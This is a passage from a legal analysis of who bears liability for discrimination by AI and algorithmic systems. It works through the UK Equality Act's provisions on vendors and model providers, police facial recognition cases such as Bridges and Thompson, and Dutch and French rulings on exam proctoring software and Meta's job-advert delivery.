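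Section 55 poses a greater legal risk to recruitment vendors because it prohibits discrimination by anyone who provides an employment service, which includes finding jobs for people and supplying employers with workers. A site that matches jobseekers to vacancies fits this description well. Software that only scores people who have already applied to an employer fits it less well, and a general-purpose language model hardly fits it at all. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems".

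### Vendors as agents

Under section 109, whatever an agent does "with the authority of the principal" counts as the principal's act, so an employer is responsible for discrimination by an agent it has authorised. Section 110 makes the agent liable as well, so a rejected applicant could sue a vendor that had acted as the employer's agent.

The Act does not define an agent, and British courts have used the ordinary legal meaning. In *Kemeh v Ministry of Defence* (2014), the Court of Appeal refused to treat a contractor's employee as the ministry's agent merely because her work benefited the ministry. A vendor that sells the same software to hundreds of employers on its own terms looks more like an independent supplier than an agent. The case for agency is stronger if an employer lets the vendor run the whole first round of selection and reject people in the employer's name.

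This route fails against a model provider because the employer has not authorised the provider to do anything and may not know which model the vendor uses. Even a vendor that was the employer's agent would be liable only if the employer broke the Act, so an employer's successful justification would protect the vendor too. The vendor would also escape liability if it reasonably relied on the employer's statement that the conduct was lawful.

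### Instructing, causing or inducing discrimination

Section 111 prohibits one person from instructing, causing or inducing another to commit a "basic contravention" (a breach of one of the Act's main duties) against a third. Either the victim or the EHRC can sue. An attempt to cause or induce discrimination is enough, even if the contravention never happens.

Subsection 7 limits the section to people who are "in a position to commit a basic contravention in relation to" the person they influence. A vendor usually meets this condition, because it supplies a service to the employer and could in principle discriminate against it. In *Allison Bailey v Stonewall Equality Ltd & Ors* (Court of Appeal, 2025), both sides accepted that supplying services to an organisation created the required relationship. Microsoft would probably have met the condition in relation to Uber.

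A model provider that sells only to vendors probably would not have the relationship the subsection requires, because it deals with the vendor and the employer is the one that discriminates. A claimant could reply that a provider open to all customers could discriminate against any employer that asked for access. But the subsection refers to a "relationship", and an employer that has never dealt with the provider hardly has a relationship with it.

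The second difficulty is showing that the supplier caused the discrimination. Allison Bailey, a barrister with gender-critical beliefs, sued her chambers and Stonewall, an LGBT charity that ran a workplace scheme the chambers had joined. Stonewall's head of trans inclusion had complained to the chambers about her tweets. The chambers investigated and found that two of them had probably breached her professional duties. An employment tribunal awarded her £22,000 against the chambers, for that finding and for publicly announcing an earlier investigation, but dismissed her claim against Stonewall.

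Her appeal produced the Court of Appeal's first ruling on the section, according to *Bailey v Stonewall* (McBride, 2026), an article from the chambers of Bailey's barrister. Lady Justice Whipple set out two steps. A claimant must first show that the discrimination would not have happened without the defendant's act. The tribunal must then judge whether the defendant ought to be liable, considering factors such as foreseeability, the reasons for the act and whether someone else's later conduct broke the chain of causation. The claim passed the first step because Stonewall's complaint had prompted the relevant part of the investigation. It failed at the second because the effective cause was how Bailey's chambers handled the investigation.

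On Uber's version of events, a claim against Microsoft would have failed at the first step, since Manjang had passed every computer check. If the software had instead wrongly rejected his face, Microsoft could still have argued that Uber broke the chain of causation by deciding the consequences of a failed match and refusing him a proper review. This argument is weaker when the deployer automates more. If an employer's system rejects everyone below a certain score and nobody reviews the results, the employer made its choice before the applicant applied, and the outcome then depends only on the score.

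Motive also matters, although the Court of Appeal refused to make it a fixed requirement. Whipple found it hard to imagine liability without some mental element connecting the defendant's act to the protected characteristic. A software company normally sells its product to make money, without thinking about a particular applicant's race. The result might be different if the company knew its product marked down older people and sold it anyway. Bailey's case concerned direct discrimination and victimisation, so the court did not have to decide how much motive should count when the employer's wrong is indirect discrimination, which needs no motive.

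Inducing is harder to prove because it requires persuasion and some deliberate conduct. A vendor whose sales staff persuaded an employer to reject everyone below a certain score might have induced it to use a discriminatory practice, but a provider that sells access to a model for any lawful purpose has not persuaded anyone to adopt that practice.

The law may change. The UK Supreme Court's *Bailey (Appellant) v Stonewall Equality Limited and others (Respondents)* (2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date for Bailey's further appeal on the test for causation. In the Court of Appeal, she argued that a defendant should be liable if the protected characteristic significantly influenced its act and the discrimination would not otherwise have happened. That test would remove the argument about a break in the chain of causation, but a protected characteristic does not usually influence a company's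 decision to sell software. A win for Bailey might therefore do little for people in Manjang's position.

### Knowingly helping

Under section 112, a person must not "knowingly help another" to break the Act's main duties. The section has no equivalent of subsection 7, so a model provider is not excluded merely because it supplies the employer through a vendor. The help need not be extensive. The House of Lords took a broad view of similar words in *Anyanwu v South Bank Student Union* (2001), in which two Black students claimed that their university had helped the student union to dismiss them. The judge in Manjang's case cited the same decision on the need to hear discrimination claims in full.

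The obstacle is proving what the provider knew. A provider that has never tested its model on CVs can say it did not know an employer would use it to discriminate. Knowing that a model sometimes shows bias is probably not enough, because an employer may correct for the bias or be able to justify the practice. The union's request to Microsoft suggests a way to strengthen such a claim. If a provider kept supplying its model after receiving a letter that named the product and the deployer and included evidence of unequal results, it would find it harder to claim it did not know.

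The supplier also has a defence if it reasonably relied on the customer's statement that its conduct was lawful. In many software contracts the customer promises to obey the law, and suppliers would presumably point to that promise. A tribunal would have to decide whether relying on a standard clause is still reasonable after a detailed warning.

Sections 111 and 112 can also work together, because a breach of section 112 is one of the contraventions that section 111 covers. If a vendor knowingly helped an employer to discriminate, a provider that had caused the vendor to do so could be liable. The relationship that section 111(7) requires would then be between the provider and the vendor, its own customer. But the claimant would need to prove both the vendor's knowledge and the provider's causal role.

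### What the burden shift can do

Section 136 shifts the burden of proof in claims under all these sections. Manjang first had to prove that Uber applied the practices he complained of and that they disadvantaged both people of his race and him personally. Uber's own barrister quoted the Supreme Court's ruling in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that a claimant need not establish the reason for the group's disadvantage. This helps claimants when a model makes the decision, because they don't have to explain how it reached its result.

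The shifting burden of proof helps less against a supplier. Figures showing that an employer shortlists fewer older applicants may be enough to make the employer justify its practice. They do not show that a vendor knew about the gap or that a model provider caused it, which are the facts that matter under sections 111 and 112. Uber's lawyers also relied on an earlier ruling that a defendant's failure to supply information does not automatically raise a presumption of discrimination. A provider's secrecy would therefore not shift the burden on its own.

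### What the EHRC can do, and what it can afford

Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that Manjang could not have afforded to sue Uber without financial help from the EHRC. Ali-Adib explains that cases about AI are rare in Britain because they may need data scientists as expert witnesses, supply chains can cross borders, and a large company can spend heavily on every legal point. Employment tribunals do not normally order the loser to pay the winner's costs, so even a successful claimant may be left with a large bill.

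The EHRC can act without an individual claimant. Under the Equality Act 2006 it can investigate an organisation that it suspects of an unlawful act, issue a notice requiring an action plan, make a binding agreement with the organisation or ask a court for an injunction. It could use these powers against a vendor or provider only if that company had itself broken the law, for instance under section 111 or 112. Its power to hold inquiries is wider. It can examine a whole industry and require people to hand over information and documents even if it does not suspect them of anything. It could use an inquiry to compare the results of several recruitment products and ask their vendors about the models behind them, but it could not use the inquiry's report to declare that a named company had acted unlawfully.

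Stephenson told the Committee that the EHRC has strong evidence-gathering powers and can examine the data behind a system that appears to discriminate. It cannot approve or block an AI product before its release. Its main limit is capacity. In 2012 the government set the EHRC's budget at £17.1 million, then the minimum for its statutory functions, and the budget had been frozen since. Stephenson calculated that the freeze amounted to a 35% cut over ten years, though she expected a small increase for the coming financial year. Over the same period the EHRC had taken on new work, such as enforcing gender pay gap reporting, and the government had not held a promised conversation about the EHRC's future AI capacity.

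The shortage has shaped the EHRC's work on AI. Smulian's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks* reported that the EHRC had no plans to write dedicated guidance on the government's AI principles because it would have had to reallocate significant resources. For 2024–25 it chose to focus on digital exclusion, recruitment and police facial recognition. It has also published guidance and six case studies explaining the public sector equality duty to public bodies that buy or use AI.

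The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16* (2026) advertised an event about the EHRC's message to organisations on AI and proxy data, which is information such as a postcode that can stand in for a protected characteristic. Such advice can help employers and councils choose and test products better, but it does not give them access to the model or a way to make its provider change it.

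## Police facial recognition in Britain: duties a public body cannot pass to its supplier

At a full hearing, Manjang would have had to prove that Uber's face check put Black couriers at a disadvantage. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, won a case against a police force over similar technology without showing that it had disadvantaged anyone. He did not need to, because the public sector equality duty requires public bodies to look for possible discrimination themselves.

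### The cameras in Cardiff and the privacy ruling

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. The Court of Appeal described the system in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Cameras filmed passers-by, and NEC's NeoFace Watch software measured each face, compared the measurements with those of 400 to 800 people on a watchlist, and gave each pair of faces a similarity score. A score above a set threshold produced an alert, which an officer checked before anyone approached the person. Manufacturers generally suggest a threshold, but most systems let the customer change it. The software immediately deleted the measurements of anyone it did not match.

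Bridges said that the cameras had captured him twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and no officer spoke to him. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds in August 2020.

One ground was the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A public body may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law", so published rules must limit its officers' discretion. The force's documents let it put anyone it wanted intelligence about on a watchlist, and did not limit where it could use the cameras. The court also found the force's data protection assessment inadequate. But it held that the use of the cameras was proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor.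 A force could therefore answer the privacy objection by writing a more precise policy.

### What the force had not found out

The third successful ground was the equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The modern duty goes back to the 1999 inquiry into the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. The duty governs how an authority reaches a decision rather than the outcome. The authority must consider equality before it adopts a policy, keep doing so afterwards, and obtain relevant information that it lacks.

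As part of its defence, South Wales Police pointed out that officers checked each alert. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and that the checks did not show whether the force's software was biased.

The force also relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were wrong. The software had wrongly flagged 124 men and 84 women, and the officer saw no sign of bias. However, he had counted only people who triggered an alert, and an error rate also depends on how many people the cameras scanned. If they had scanned 200,000 men and 200,000 women, the software would have wrongly flagged 62 in every 100,000 men and 42 in every 100,000 women. If they had scanned 300,000 men and 100,000 women, the rates would have been 41 for men and 84 for women, a bias against women instead of men. The force could not tell which was closer to the truth because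 it had deleted the unmatched faces to protect people's privacy.

An NEC manager told the court that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, and that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that these assurances were not enough to rule out bias. The judges did not decide who was right. They said NEC's secrecy might be understandable but did not enable the force to meet its own duty. The force had never satisfied itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

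The duty is non-delegable, which means that a supplier may provide evidence, but the public body has to judge whether that evidence is good enough for the way it plans to use the product. If the public body could accept the supplier's word, nobody with a duty to the people in front of the cameras would have considered how the software affected them. The duty requires only reasonable steps, and the words "independent verification" suggest that a force could comply by testing the product without seeing the training data.

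*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) presents the case as a question of whether the government or the person affected should have to test for discrimination. The Court of Appeal put that burden on the government. Bridges won even though there was no evidence that this particular software was biased.

He received no compensation. The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully, and both sides agreed that no other remedy was necessary. Section 156 of the Equality Act prevents anyone from suing for damages over a breach of the public sector equality duty, so claimants have to use judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. NEC was not a defendant, and the ruling did not require it to disclose its data or change its software.

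### A biased search that police knew about

After the judgment, the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, obtained Home Office funding to test facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, ran the tests for the Met and South Wales Police. The judges Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, record the Met's account that the tests found no statistically significant differences by sex or race. The software wrongly flagged about one person in 6,000 at a similarity threshold of 0.6 and with a watchlist of 10,000.

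A second test, of a different product, gave worse results. Police across Britain can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from CCTV or a phone. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they make around 25,000 searches a month, using software the Home Office bought from the company Cognitec.

Testers for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer's own photograph was not in the collection, so any match was false. The table gives the share of those searches that produced a false match at a threshold of 0.8.

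| Person in the search image | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The 9.9% figure means that when the software searched for a Black woman who was not in the collection, it offered at least one other person as a possible match about one time in ten. It is not the rate at which police misidentify Black women. The risk falls mainly on the people whose custody photographs come up. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, each photographed several times, so the exact figure is less certain than the existence of a gap. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test collection, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike.

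Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the software also missed more true matches. When the right photograph was in the collection, the software returned it as the top match in 91.9% of searches, compared with 99.9% with no threshold. At 0.9, it found 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for possible matches, and the share of searches that produced them fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the Council reversed its decision the next month. When the test results came out in December 2025, neither the Council nor the Home Office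 would say which threshold the police were using. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called the delay disappointing.

The equality duty may do little to prevent such a decision. The documents suggest that police chiefs knew the higher threshold significantly reduced bias and weighed this against its effect on investigations. Under *Bridges*, a court would ask whether they had considered equality rigorously, but would let them decide how much weight to give it.

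A person whom police wrongly investigated could bring a stronger claim for indirect discrimination, since section 29 of the Equality Act also covers public functions. The police would then have to justify the lower threshold, and would point to the extra leads and the officers who check every match. The claimant could reply that better software was available. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades since the police version had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). If so, the Home Office would be partly responsible for keeping the old version, and the police for choosing the threshold.

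### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

In February 2024 Metropolitan Police cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, began a legal challenge that May. The Met rewrote its policy in September 2024 and, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, paid Thompson to settle his damages claim.

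The two continued their challenge against the new policy, arguing that it still left officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras. The High Court rejected the claim on 21 April 2026. Unlike the South Wales documents, the policy limits live facial recognition to three kinds of operation and sets criteria for watchlists and locations. For example, a crime hotspot must be in the worst quarter of its police area for crime or for how fast crime is rising.

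The claimants did not rely on the equality duty or argue that the cameras were disproportionate. Their lawyer suggested that the policy could lead the Met to use cameras more in areas where many people from ethnic minorities live, but Holgate and Farbey found the point "no more than faintly asserted". The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the legal test. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) argues that the claimants missed an opportunity by not relying on the equality duty. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

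The argument about locations would have raised a problem that no test of the software can detect. If the software made equal numbers of mistakes per 100,000 faces in every ethnic group, but the police scanned Black Londoners twice as often as white Londoners, a Black Londoner would face twice the risk of a false alert. Similarly, if a council used a general-purpose model only to look for fraud among benefit claimants, any errors would fall on that group, even if the model treated everyone alike.

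In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government promised a statutory framework for the use of facial recognition and similar technologies by the police and other public bodies. It would give specific powers and obligations to those authorised to use the technology, and create an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) identifies the Police Reform Bill as the legislation that would introduce the framework, with a separate code planned for businesses. The obligations described so far fall on users, not on the companies that make the software. The plan concerns biometric and surveillance technology, so it would not cover a language model that sorts housing applications.

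### When a private supplier has human rights duties

Section 6 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right. Police forces and councils are public authorities in everything they do. The section also covers a private body when it performs "functions of a public nature", unless the particular act is private. A victim can sue under section 7, normally within a year, and a court can award damages under section 8 if compensation is necessary. The Equality Act uses the same test, so a private company owes the public sector equality duty when it exercises a public function.

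The leading case, *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), concerned an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the council had placed in a care home run by a private company, Southern Cross. The council paid most of her fees. When the company tried to make her leave after a dispute with her family, she relied on her right to respect for her home. The House of Lords ruled against her by three to two. The majority considered the council's task of arranging care to be public, but not the company's task of providing it for profit under a contract. Lord Bingham and Baroness Hale dissented, giving more weight to the state's responsibility for people who need care and to the public money that paid for it. Parliament reversed the result in 2008, but only for care.

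On the majority's reasoning, NEC had no human rights duties towards Bridges, because it licensed software to the police and took no part in deciding whom to look for or stop. A model provider is even further removed, since it may not know that a public body uses its model. But a company that takes over a public decision, such as a contractor hired by a council to decide who gets social housing, could well be performing a public function. In *R (Weaver) v London & Quadrant Housing Trust* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that a housing association was bound by the Human Rights Act when it ended a social tenancy.

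### A council that buys an assistant

Suppose a council buys an assistant that a vendor built on another company's language model. Housing officers use it to summarise applications and suggest how urgent each one is. Only the council owes the equality duty and duties under the Human Rights Act. An applicant can seek judicial review if the council never examined the assistant for bias. She can also sue the council for discrimination if it ranked her lower for an unlawful reason because of the assistant.

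Under *Bridges*, the council could not defend itself by saying the model's training data was secret. It could take reasonable steps of its own, such as running matched applications through the assistant. It would also have to repeat the tests, because the duty is ongoing and a provider can update the model behind the product. An officer's final decision would not be enough of a safeguard, especially if the officer read only the assistant's summary and could not see what it left out.

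The duty is harder to meet with a general-purpose model than with facial recognition. The police could test a single task, but a council's assistant can help with housing applications, draft letters, summarise social workers' notes and answer questions about benefits. A good test result on housing applications is little evidence about the other tasks. The council would have to test each use that could affect people, or prevent staff from using the assistant for it.

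The EHRC published guidance for public bodies, *Artificial Intelligence: meeting the Public Sector Equality Duty*, in September 2022. It advises them to apply the duty to systems they buy as well as those they build, to assess the likely effects on people with different protected characteristics before use, to be open about how they use AI, and to keep each system under review. In separate advice on procurement, the EHRC recommends that authorities address equality in the specification, the criteria for choosing a supplier and the contract terms, where relevant and proportionate.

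The replacement of the police database software shows how much a buyer can achieve in this way. The Home Office chose IDEMIA's algorithm in an open competition, partly on the basis of how well each bidder's algorithm performed in the Home Office's own tests. The Home Office says police can use the new algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation. No court had ordered a supplier to change anything, but suppliers had to show their results to compete for the contract.

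A council has less bargaining power than the Home Office, which was buying for every police force in the country. The council is one customer among many, and its contract is with the vendor rather than the model provider. It can require the vendor to allow independent tests, give notice before the underlying model changes and correct any bias the tests reveal. The vendor can correct bias by rewriting its prompts or switching to another model, but it usually cannot change the model itself. Councils that bought together and set the same tests could give model providers a commercial reason to reduce bias, since vendors would want models that passed. If the vendor refuses the tests, the council must still satisfy itself about bias, and if it cannot, the lawful course may be not to buy.

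## Exam software, job adverts and credit scores: three European disputes

The police in *Bridges* lost because British law required them to check for discrimination before anyone complained. The EU's equality directives do not impose a comparable duty on each public body, so a case usually begins when someone notices a disadvantage and has to decide whom to complain against. Complainants have targeted a Dutch university that bought exam software, the platform that chose who saw job adverts, and companies that sold credit scores.

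### What the EU equality directives cover

A directive obliges each member state to write certain rules into its own law. Four directives make up most of EU anti-discrimination law.

| Directive | Protected characteristics | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Race Equality Directive (2000/43) | Race, ethnic origin | Work, social protection, education, goods and services, including housing |
| Employment Equality Directive (2000/78) | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work |
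| Gender Goods and Services Directive (2004/113) | Sex | Goods and services, except education and the content of media and advertising |
| Recast Gender Equality Directive (2006/54) | Sex | Work |

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that national laws still differ, although the directives use similar definitions. States may protect people more widely than the directives require, and many do. In a state that has done only the minimum, a bank could lawfully use software that marks down older borrowers, but an employer would have to justify using software that marks down older applicants.

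All four directives shift the burden of proof, as the Equality Act does. European law has no general counterpart to the American four-fifths rule. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) treats this flexibility as intentional but says it leaves developers with little consistent guidance.

### The student whose face the software could not find

Robin Pocornie, a Black bioinformatics student at VU Amsterdam, took her exams at home during the pandemic, in the 2020–21 academic year. The university used Proctorio software, which checked through the webcam that somebody was sitting at the computer. She often received messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark", and the software shut her out several times during an exam, forcing her to log in again. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) reports that she had to sit with a lamp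 shining in her face. The software only had to detect a face, an easier task than the matching in Manjang's case.

VU denied discrimination, and Pocornie complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body. In December 2022 the Institute ruled that she had raised a presumption of discrimination, as it explains in *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Both sides agreed that the software had caused her trouble, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin. Pocornie could not effectively examine the software herself, and the Institute noted that EU case law lets a claimant in that position rely on more general data. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), for example, the Court of Justice let a researcher at a Viennese university use national labour market statistics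 because she could not readily get figures about her own employer. VU had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated.

VU had little usable evidence from its supplier, Proctorio, which denied that its software was biased and said that outside researchers had found nothing wrong. But Proctorio had not published their study, and the Institute could not examine it. The education minister had already acknowledged in a parliamentary answer (Van der Laan and Dijkgraaf, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2022) that VU was relying on a confidential study. VU also had its own login records, but in the first round it had not sufficiently compared Pocornie's experience with that of other students.

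VU then submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors, and this time the Institute accepted the evidence. In its final ruling, in October 2023, the Institute found that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students, and that hers came from causes such as a poor internet connection and her glasses. The Racism and Technology Center, which supported her, asked the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom to analyse VU's report. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) argued that the report did not prove the software was free of discrimination, and criticised the Institute for judging Pocornie's case in isolation instead of examining how the software worked in general.

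The criticism has merit, but the Institute had a legal reason to look at the individual. Like Manjang, Pocornie had to show a disadvantage to herself as well as to her group. The Institute presumed both on the basis of general research, then rejected the claim about Pocornie herself because of VU's records. It did not clear the software, and said it might discriminate in other situations. Glasses or poor light do not necessarily rule out bias either, because the software could handle them less well when the face is dark. Testing that would require the results of many dark-skinned students.

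The Institute also excused VU for not testing the software in advance, because the university had relied on Proctorio's information under the pressure of the pandemic, according to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. South Wales Police could not rely on NEC's assurances, because the public sector equality duty required the force to satisfy itself about the software. By contrast, the Dutch Institute was deciding whether one student had suffered discrimination, and a university can defeat such a claim without having checked its software. Pocornie did win on VU's handling of her complaint, which took seven months, a delay the Institute attributed to racial discrimination. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised and said it would reconsider whether and how to hold exams remotely.

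The interim ruling offers a rejected applicant a way to begin a case against an employer that uses a general-purpose model. She could cite published research on the model instead of testing the employer's product. But while research on face detection mostly found bias in the same direction, Gao and colleagues found that newer language models often favoured the groups that an older one had put at a disadvantage. The applicant would therefore probably need research on the model the employer used, tested on a similar task, and she may not know which model that was.

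An employer that scores CVs with a language model could find it harder than VU to rebut the presumption of discrimination. VU's records showed how often each student had to log in again. A low CV score comes with no error message, so the employer would have to show why the model gave it. If its vendor cooperates, the employer could run the applicant's CV again after changing the detail suspected of lowering the score, but otherwise it may be unable to rebut the presumption.

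### When the defendant will not answer

EU law gives a rejected job applicant no general right to find out why she was rejected. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, applied to the German company Speech Design in 2006. The company rejected her without an interview, advertised again, and rejected her a second time. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked who had got the job. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that the directives did not entitle her to know whether the company had hired someone else.

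However, the Court added that a refusal to give any information could be one of the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. A national court should consider it alongside the other facts, including whether the employer disputed that she had the required skills and why it never interviewed her. This is close to the British position that Uber's lawyers relied on, that silence alone does not shift the burden of proof.

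An employer that uses a language model may be unable to answer rather than unwilling, and an older case, *Danfoss* (1989), helps claimants more here. A Danish company paid its workers individual supplements under a system that nobody outside management could follow, and men earned on average 6.85% more than women. The Court held that when a pay system is totally opaque and women on average earn less across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice is not discriminatory. An employer that buys an opaque scoring product arguably creates the same problem, whether or not it understands the product. But a claimant relying on *Danfoss* needs figures about many people, which the woman with 41 rejections does not have.

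Neither ruling makes a model provider's silence count against it, since the provider is not the defendant. The silence can still harm the provider's customers. An employer that could lose a case because nobody can explain a score has reason to require its vendor, by contract, to supply test results and help with litigation.

### Why Facebook had to answer for its job adverts

Global Witness, a British campaign organisation, avoided the problem of the single claimant by running its own test, posting job adverts on Facebook in several countries between 2022 and 2023. It copied real vacancies from the job site Indeed, used neutral pictures and wording, paid Facebook to show the adverts, and checked about a week later who had seen them. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described this method in an October 2026 interview, Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın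 iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Across the countries tested, men saw 90.9% of the adverts for jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

The two organisations complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled against Meta Platforms Ireland on 18 February 2025. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarise the reasons in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Meta was not the employer, but the Institute classed showing job adverts to Facebook users as a service, so Meta had a duty not to discriminate against those users. The experiment raised a presumption of indirect discrimination,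 which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found.

The Institute had already taken a broad view of services in a case about Breeze, a Dutch dating app that asked whether its own matching algorithm was lawful. As *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) recounts, the Institute reasoned that if the app worked sufficiently worse for non-white users, they had less access to it, so showing their profiles less often was indirect discrimination. On this view, a company can discriminate against users who have full accounts if its algorithm serves them worse.

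Meta could not shift responsibility to others. Its spokesperson had said that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. That restriction protects users from biased employers, but it also made the cause easier to find, since only Meta's own system had selected men to see the mechanic's job. Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm used sex, age, location and interests. Unlike VU, it could not say that a supplier had withheld data about the system, because it had built the system. Meta argued throughout, unsuccessfully, that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

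The complainants also did not have to find a woman who had missed a particular job. The Court of Justice had accepted in *Feryn* (2008) that discrimination can exist without an identifiable victim, in a case about a Belgian employer who said publicly that his company would not hire immigrants to fit doors. A complaint about a whole practice suits algorithms because their effect on one person is often too small or uncertain to prove. The experiment had limits too. Bannor said that some age groups also saw certain adverts more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

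The French Defender of Rights, the public body that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two French organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. It found that Facebook treated its users "differently because of their gender", according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, and classed this as indirect discrimination.

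That wording doesn't fit easily with the category of indirect discrimination. Treating people differently because of their sex is ordinarily direct discrimination, which a company can justify only in narrow circumstances, and Meta had conceded in the Dutch case that its data included sex. Both bodies nonetheless chose indirect discrimination, which is easier to justify. They probably had no need to go further, since the skewed audiences were enough for that finding, but their choice might help a platform in a later case if it can show a good reason for its system.

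Facebook's advertising system is a narrow tool, and the finding depended on Meta's direct relationship with its users. A company that offers the public a chatbot would have a similar relationship. If the chatbot mostly suggested nursing to women who asked for career ideas, and engineering to men with the same interests, those users could complain about the service. The woman with the career break used no such service, but the Dutch reasoning could reach a vendor whose site matched her with vacancies, as Facebook did for its users.

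### Rulings without sanctions

Neither body could fine Meta. The Dutch Institute's rulings are not binding and carry no fines or damages, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the French Defender recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the display of job adverts non-discriminatory, and gave them three months. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options. If an organisation ignores a recommendation, the Defender can tell it to comply by a deadline and then publish a special report, a measure that relies on embarrassment.

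The rulings can matter more in court. The Defender can submit observations to judges, and in 2025 it issued 120 decisions submitting observations and 100 making recommendations, according to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). A woman who sued Meta in France could cite the October decision, though she would still have to persuade the court that the system had put her at a disadvantage. Dutch complainants can also take an Institute ruling to a civil court, but the court does not have to follow it.

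The US Justice Department sued Meta in 2022 over skewed delivery of housing adverts, and Meta agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the system compares the people who see a housing, job or credit advert with those eligible to see it. If too many men are seeing it, the system changes its bids to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women. The Dutch and French bodies could identify the same kind of fault but could not order such a detailed repair.

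The EU has since set minimum standards for equality bodies in Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, adopted in May 2024. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put them into national law. The four older directives required an equality body only for race and sex, and the new ones add religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Governments must make their equality bodies independent and give them enough staff, money and technical resources for their tasks. The directives' explanatory recitals mention the ability to assess automated systems.

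Under the new rules, equality bodies can investigate possible discrimination and have effective rights to the information they need to establish it. They must also be able to take part in court cases, at least by submitting observations, and states must give them one further role, such as suing in their own name or on behalf of victims. For cases about AI, access to information is probably the most valuable of these. Had the Dutch Institute been able to demand Proctorio's confidential study, it could at least have judged how good the study was. (For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act gives such bodies a separate power to request documents.)

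States may still choose whether their equality bodies issue non-binding opinions or binding decisions. A government that chooses opinions must provide for follow-up, such as requiring the organisation to report back, but it need not give its equality body the power to fine anyone. Where a model provider has no office in the country and no direct duty to the person affected, access to its documents will depend on how that country's law is written.

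### When a credit score counts as the decision

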